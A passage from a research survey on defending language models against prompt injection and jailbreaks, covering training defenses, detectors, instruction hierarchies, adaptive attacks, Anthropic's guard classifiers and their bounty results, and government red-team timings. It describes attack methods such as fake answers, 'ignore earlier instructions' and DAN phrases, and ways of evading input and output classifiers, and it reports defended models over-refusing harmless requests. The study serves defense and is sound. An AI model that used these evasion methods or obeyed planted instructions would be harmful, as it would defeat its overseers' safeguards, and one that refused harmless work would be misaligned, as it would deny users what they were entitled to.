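| Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Human-written attacks from a competition | 52% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
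| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Training on two simple kinds of attack therefore protected the models against a range of human-written attacks, and to some extent against TAP. But the choice of those two kinds mattered. In a version without the filter, the best of six attacks succeeded against Llama 41% of the time before training. This fell to 16% after training on plain added instructions alone, 3% after training on fake answers alone, and zero after training on both. So plain added instructions alone did not teach the model the rule completely.

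Stating the rule in the prompt worked much less well than StruQ. One fake-answer attack succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended Llama and never succeeded against StruQ. A sentence telling the model not to follow instructions in the data reduced the rate only to 83%. One worked example reduced it to 48%, and repeating the original task after the data reduced it to 39%.

An earlier defense, BIPIA, also marked the data and fine-tuned the model, but its planted instructions came from a different source than its legitimate ones. Attacks that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions succeeded against BIPIA 5% of the time on its own test data and 54% of the time on StruQ's. Chen and colleagues suspect that BIPIA's model learned to ignore instructions in a certain style rather than instructions in a certain location. This is a guess, because the two defenses also differed in their base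 models and filters.

### Teaching the model what not to answer

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right answer. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers, though, so this does little to lower the probability of the particular answer the attacker wants. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained on both. Each example consists of a prompt *x* with a planted instruction, a good response that answers the user, and a bad response that answers the planted instruction. Training minimizes

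*L* = −log σ(β[log(*p*(good | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(good | *x*)) − log(*p*(bad | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(bad | *x*))])

Here *p* is the probability that the current model gives a response, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the good response relative to the bad one.

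SecAlign trains on the same two simple kinds of attack as StruQ, mostly plain added instructions. On Llama-3-8B, the strongest optimized attack succeeded 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 27% and 1%. None of these optimized attacks appeared in training, so changing the training signal greatly improved generalization without adding any new techniques. The proportions of the two attacks also changed, but the larger share of plain added instructions is unlikely to explain the improvement, because training on them was less effective in the StruQ experiment.

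The main test placed the injection at the end of the data, as the training examples did. A model that had learned to ignore the last instruction it read, no matter who gave it, would therefore have passed.

### A shortcut through position

That is roughly what happened when *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied this training to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the model on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a model uses tools such as email and files. In one task, the user asked the model to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment. The user's request was the last instruction in the prompt, and the model returned an empty reply.

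The researchers then put about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. This one change raised the model's task completion on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%, while attack success rose only from 0% to 1.9%. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks, but it often failed to call tools properly. The defense didn't improve the other models in this way.

Meta-SecAlign also trains a model on good and bad responses that the model itself wrote. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, the responses were better written, but attack success on AgentDojo rose to 7.7%, probably because some of the training taught the model to imitate GPT-5's style.

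Several results suggest that the final model learned more than where planted instructions tend to appear. In training, it saw them only at the start or end of the data. When the researchers mixed two to ten of them into news articles, it still followed none, while the original model followed 52.9%. Its training also contained no tool use, yet attack success on InjecAgent, another test of models with tools, fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. It also became much better at rewording commands without carrying them out. A model that simply dropped instructions could not do this. The final model is still far from secure, because GCG attacks made for it succeeded 47.1% of the time.

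In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar shortcuts in models trained with StruQ and the original SecAlign. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the undefended model. Adding one word that often appears in attacks to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%. Whether the refusals in the first test were mistakes depends on where the questions were placed, since a model trained this way should ignore a question in the data section. But the landlord example shows the same fault with a request in the user's own message.

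### Ranking the sources

A boundary between instructions and data is too simple for an assistant that takes instructions from several parties. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, ranks the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools such as web search. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples where they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across several levels and the model had to satisfy every part. They also trained it on conflicting instructions, where it had to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

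The researchers deliberately left some attacks out of training, including injections through tools other than web browsing, attempts to extract passwords from the system message, and jailbreaks. They report that resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30% anyway. This is weaker evidence for teaching a rule about sources than it would be if training had included no similar examples. The injection data contained user messages that told the model to become "DAN", as many jailbreaks do, and the model learned to refuse them. The trained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

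OpenAI has since turned the ranking into a more demanding exercise. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a way of narrowing down the acceptable responses. Let *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> be the responses that satisfy the sources considered so far, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> those that satisfy the next source. Then

*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if any response satisfies both, and otherwise *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub>

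Suppose a developer asks for answers in French, the user asks for fewer than 50 words, and a web page asks for German. Only short French answers satisfy the first two requests, and none of those is in German, so the model ignores the page. But if the page asks the model to include a link, a short French answer can do that, so the definition lets the request through. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the model to ignore every instruction from a web page or tool, which also rules out useful ones.

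Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a fixed format. A short program can check whether the model obeyed, so the model can't earn a reward by impressing a judge. For each task, an attacking model wrote a lower-ranked message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, to discourage the model from refusing everything.

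Training raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 63.8% to 88.2% when human testers adapted their attacks to it. The trained model also resisted more attacks that used a fake system message, a strategy the researchers had set aside for testing. On general chat, it won 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older o1, down from 71% before training. The gains in resistance are good evidence that training on trivial tasks can protect a model in realistic ones. They are weaker evidence for the rule alone, because the attacking model's instructions encouraged it to try many strategies, and it may have discovered some of the test attacks itself.

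*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and accounts for how serious each violation is.

### How commercial models compare

The Meta-SecAlign paper also tested commercial models, placing the planted instructions in a tool's output. The table shows attack success rates. WASP tests web browsing, and SEP hides an extra instruction in the text of an ordinary writing or analysis task.

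| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| WASP | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| SEP | 52.6% | 74.6% | 4.0% |

The two commercial models, both from 2025, resisted nearly all the attacks on agents but often followed planted instructions in ordinary text. Their developers may have trained them mainly on agent tasks, or the models may respond more to what an instruction would do than to where it came from. Their defenses are secret, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

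### Detectors and the material they learn from

A detector can learn about sources too, by looking for instructions in documents that should contain none. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested a public detector from the company Protect AI, trained on attacks that users type directly. It detected instructions hidden in documents only when they told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so it had apparently learned the vocabulary of one technique.

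The researchers then trained their own detectors on encyclopedia-style documents, 60% of which had an ordinary instruction inserted at the start, middle or end. None of these insertions used a trick to make the instruction more persuasive. On documents from another collection, a detector built on DeBERTa still identified an average of 99.12% of injected documents, in tests that included fake answers and commands to ignore earlier instructions. The tests didn't include encoded attacks, most of which Akhi's DeBERTa classifier had missed.

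False alarms were the main problem. The same detector flagged none of the clean documents from its own collection but 12.44% of those from the other. Position mattered again, because detectors trained on instructions in only one place did much worse when the instruction appeared elsewhere.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) focused on false alarms. Its training data includes ordinary chatbot conversations, in which users have no reason to attack themselves. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, its detector caught 94.8% of injections, compared with 20.4% for the best earlier detector. Much of that difference came from the size of the underlying model. Built on a version of DeBERTa as small as the earlier detector's, the PromptShield detector caught 43.2%. The test used new datasets and wordings but mostly the same types of attack as training. The researchers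 also chose the thresholds on the test data, which they say they should have avoided.

Detecting injections by their wording works especially poorly when they are subtle. Munirathinam (2026) reports in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that text-matching rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly override the original task, but only 35% to 45% of attacks planted in documents without explicit override wording.

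Looking for any instruction in the data can also flag useful ones, such as a grammar tool telling a writing assistant to use the active voice. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a detector to sort inputs into three classes: those with instructions that conflict with the task, those with instructions that support it, and those without instructions. The detector uses the model's attention, which measures how strongly each token of the input is linked to each token of the task. These links tend to be weaker when the input conflicts with the task.

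The detector was better at finding attacks when it separated the two harmless classes than when it only distinguished attacks from everything else. Jia and colleagues suggest that supporting and conflicting instructions can look alike, so the extra label helps the detector learn the difference. The detector also worked on kinds of application missing from its training data. But an instruction can support the task without having any authority. For example, a hotel's web page might tell a booking assistant to choose the most expensive room, which would still complete the task of booking a hotel.

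### The price of ignoring instructions

Ignoring a planted instruction can also damage the user's work. For example, a translator should translate the sentence "Send me the report by Friday", whoever wrote it. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 tests that show whether a model obeyed such text, handled it as data or ignored it. In one, the task is to list the universities in a passage, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model has obeyed the planted text if it answers "California", handled it as data if it adds Stanford to the list, and ignored it if it omits Stanford.

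The researchers define security as the share of cases in which the model did not obey, and fidelity as the share in which it did not ignore the text. No model scored high on both. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 63.4% and 90.4%. The table shows what happened when developers added defenses to open models, including DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt:

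| Model | Security | Fidelity | Text handled as data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| With DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| With Meta-SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| With Meta-SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |

The fidelity score makes the undefended models look better than they were. A model that answers only "California" has abandoned the list, but it counts as faithful because it hasn't ignored the planted text. The last column better shows whether users got what they asked for. By that measure, Meta-SecAlign improved both models, while DefensiveTokens made Llama-3.1-8B worse, a difference that ASR alone would barely show.

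In another 252 tests with tools, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never obeyed the planted text. Their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%, compared with 31.7% for Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign. None of the attacks adapted to the models, so the models may not resist a determined attacker as well.

Part of the loss comes from what the defenses teach. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answering the user over answering the attacker, but doesn't train it to preserve an instruction as text. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8B Meta-SecAlign model further, ranking careful handling of planted text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. On document-editing tasks, which they left out of this training entirely, the share of planted text the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed less than 1% of the time.

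A system sometimes can't tell whether a sentence is an attack, and then the right choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *C*<sub>sec</sub> be the cost of obeying an attack and *C*<sub>fid</sub> the cost of dropping a harmless sentence. In Hermon and colleagues' simple model, the system should drop the sentence when the probability of an attack is above

*C*<sub>fid</sub> / (*C*<sub>fid</sub> + *C*<sub>sec</sub>)

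For an agent that makes payments, obeying an attack might be 99 times as harmful as losing a legitimate sentence, so the agent should drop any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translator of legal documents, losing a legitimate sentence might be four times as harmful as obeying an attack, which raises the threshold to 80%. The payment agent should therefore drop a sentence with a 10% chance of being an attack, but the translator should keep it.

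## What happens when attackers adapt to the defense?

Hermon and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker sees a refusal, changes something and tries again. Testing on a held-out family of attacks doesn't capture this, because the researcher picks the family without first looking at how the defense fails, as an attacker can. The researcher then reports an average over those attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works.

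An average can hide a lot. Suppose that a defense stops 95% of attacks from families it has never met. If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

which comes to 40% for ten attempts and 92% for 50. Real attempts are not independent. If they all fail for the same reason, 50 may be hardly better than one, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. In some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, a model therefore passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attacks.

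The adaptive attacks on WIFA and ARMOR adjusted to the model they targeted, but they were general-purpose methods that nobody had redesigned around how either defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defenses, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of these defenses, although the original evaluations of most had reported rates near zero.

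A defense therefore needs a low ASR on a fixed set of attacks, but it may still be weak if it has one. Nasr and colleagues point out that public collections of attacks are small, so a defense can overfit to them, and that real attackers will always come up with something outside them. In most of machine learning, a model that handles only the common cases is still useful, but in security the attacker can choose the cases that the defense doesn't handle.

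### Does a list of techniques help the attacker?

An attacker who knows which techniques a defense covers can avoid them. Even if the list is secret, a patient attacker can reconstruct much of it by noting which attempts fail. On this view, technique-level teaching works mainly against people who don't know about it, and intent-level teaching should hold up better because it gives attackers no list of techniques to avoid.

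An attacker who avoids every technique the defense teaches may have few effective ones left. Popular techniques are popular partly because they are easy to use and still let the model give a good answer. An attacker who gives up role-play, false authority and the common encodings will spend longer and may get less useful answers. For example, most of Biswas's reworded prompt injections got past the detector but no longer controlled the target model.

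In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance. They tested two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer, of a kind that had defeated an earlier generation of Anthropic's guard classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test where guessing scores 25%, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The first attack therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

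This supports the reply, but Cunningham and colleagues also see a warning in the difference between the two scores. If disguises vary this much in how far they reduce a model's performance, attackers can probably find others that reduce it less. The problem is worse with more capable models, since a model that loses half its advantage may still be capable enough to be dangerous.

### Written rules and screened answers

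Anthropic's guard classifiers are an attempt to make attackers pay this cost. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. Somebody without training who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so one lucky answer is much less of a threat. The researchers built the classifiers in these steps:

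1. They wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A model without refusal training wrote requests in all of these categories, and answers to them.
3. The researchers varied these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, including several at once.
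4. A model read descriptions of known techniques and wrote further attacks.
5. They fine-tuned two classifiers on the results, together with ordinary harmless text. One reads the user's prompt and the other reads the answer.

The classifiers learn whether content is forbidden, so this defense is closest to an intent-level one. Only the model that writes attacks receives the descriptions of techniques, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Sharma and colleagues had first tried fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, but what it learned did not transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

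In the notation *x* = *w*(*d*(*I*)), a classifier that reads answers doesn't receive the wrapper *w*, which a classifier that reads prompts has to interpret. Usable instructions for making a weapon look much the same whether the user posed as a novelist or wrote in Base64, so disguising the request is no longer enough. The attacker also has to get the model to disguise its answer, which lowers the answer's quality.

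The output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. Since the system can't take back text the user has already seen, training gradually shifts toward judging an answer by its highest score so far.

### What the bounty hunters found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and Anthropic paid $95,000. The participants knew how the system was built and had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even when the answers needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report covered more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six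 by combining reports.

In most of the best reports, participants had exploited the grading. Some reworded a question to be so mild that the answer was barely harmful, and others drew out very long answers that earned points through length. One report that initially looked like a universal jailbreak was due to an error in the surrounding software that let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

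The researchers later reran a sample of the bounty prompts with parts of the system removed. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with ordinary refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. All of these rates are low because participants had often changed the questions, but the classifiers still reduced successful attacks far more than refusal training did.

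But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a usable version focused on chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. A subset of 5,681 attempts used techniques and transformations absent from the training variations. The set of attempts was fixed, though, and the researchers had picked the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak collection. In that paper, determined human attackers tested only the prototype, so their results don't show how well the usable version would resist them.

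### A year of repairs

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Attackers scattered a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or had the model write answers that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. This took more compute, so they put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the activations of the model writing the answer and adds almost no compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores for those cases.

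The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a "serious weakness" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
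| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 weaknesses in the older design were universal jailbreaks, and their finders reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. One universal jailbreak was found in the single classifier after 100 hours, and none was found in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

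The newer design clearly uses less computing power, but its gain in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. By chance alone, they would have exposed one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed during the program. The refusal rate may have improved less than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare the newer design's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

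A bounty also tests a defense only against the people who take part. No participant found a universal jailbreak in the third version, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How long do current safeguards hold?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having its own experts attack them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that for some kinds of malicious request, getting past the safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and seven hours for the newer one. The institute's attack team, which Davies leads, broke every system it tested.

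Protection also depended heavily on the subject. Breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, since general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to engineering effort instead. Greater capability alone apparently doesn't make safety training generalize well.

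In the spring of 2026, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This suggests that a few skilled people could still get past the safeguards in a working day. It doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the earlier seven-hour result, because the models, subjects and standards of success differ.

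In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that the refusal rate on its hacking-related jailbreak tests has since risen from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons like this can make a new model look better than it is. For instance, the prompts in the system card's fixed jailbreak tests came from models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models.

Other results are more relevant to generalization. Half of the prompts in those fixed tests came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several turns, which OpenAI says differed considerably from those used in training. Still, a new attacking model may use techniques that were already in the training data, and all these attackers were OpenAI's own.

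OpenAI defends against prompt injection by training its models on examples from an automated attacker that can keep producing new ones. The model's resistance to injection attempts in third-party material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Even at the higher rate, an attacker with 500 independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Outside checks on such figures may become rarer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute might not get access to either company's new models.

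### Generalize in advance or patch afterward?

If every defense eventually fails, a developer can try to make failures rarer or to fix them sooner. Suppose that *N* new kinds of attack get through in a year. Each does harm *F* the first time it succeeds, and then harm *h* per day for the *t* days until the developer has noticed and fixed it. The year's total is

*N*(*F* + *ht*)

Better generalization lowers *N*, the number of attacks that get through, and faster patching lowers *t*, the number of days each one keeps working. If a jailbreak is used to write spam, the first success does little harm. With *N* = 20, *F* = 1, *h* = 10 and *t* = 10, the total harm, *N*(*F* + *ht*), is 2,020. Halving *N* reduces it to 1,010, but fixing each attack within a day reduces it to 220. If the first success does harm of 10,000, as it might if someone got help with a weapon, the total is 202,000. Fixing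 each attack within a day then reduces the total by less than 1%, while halving *N* still reduces it by half.

Detection time probably differs between these cases too. People share spam jailbreaks on forums, where developers can find them, but someone planning a serious crime has a strong reason to keep a working attack private. Rapid response needs at least one observed example, so it protects least against attacks that do the most harm the first time they succeed.

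Bounties and expert testing partly solve this problem, because they let a developer see an attack before a criminal uses it. The AI Security Institute's *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this testing as a way to get weaknesses fixed, and reports that the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. A patch made at that stage can also prevent the first harmful success, if criminals would have found the same attack.

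When the possible harm is small, over-refusal is a reason to patch individual attacks rather than build a broad defense. A defense broad enough to anticipate unknown attacks can inconvenience all users all the time, as Anthropic's prototype did, whereas a patch should affect only requests that resemble one attack. In practice, a patch can affect more requests than its developer intended, as when Akhi's patch also affected harmless encoded text.

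Patching also requires control over the model. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't repair the downloaded copies, and users can leave out any guard classifier that came with them. Davies reports that the institute found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The resistance a developer trains into an open-weight model before release therefore has to last.

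Developers of closed models do both. Sharma and colleagues recommend rapid response as a complement to their classifiers, and they could revise the classifiers by generating new training data whenever they noticed a weakness. OpenAI runs a response program around the clock and retests each new model on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The retesting matters because a new model may not keep the old one's resistance. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had declined in its two newest models and adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas.
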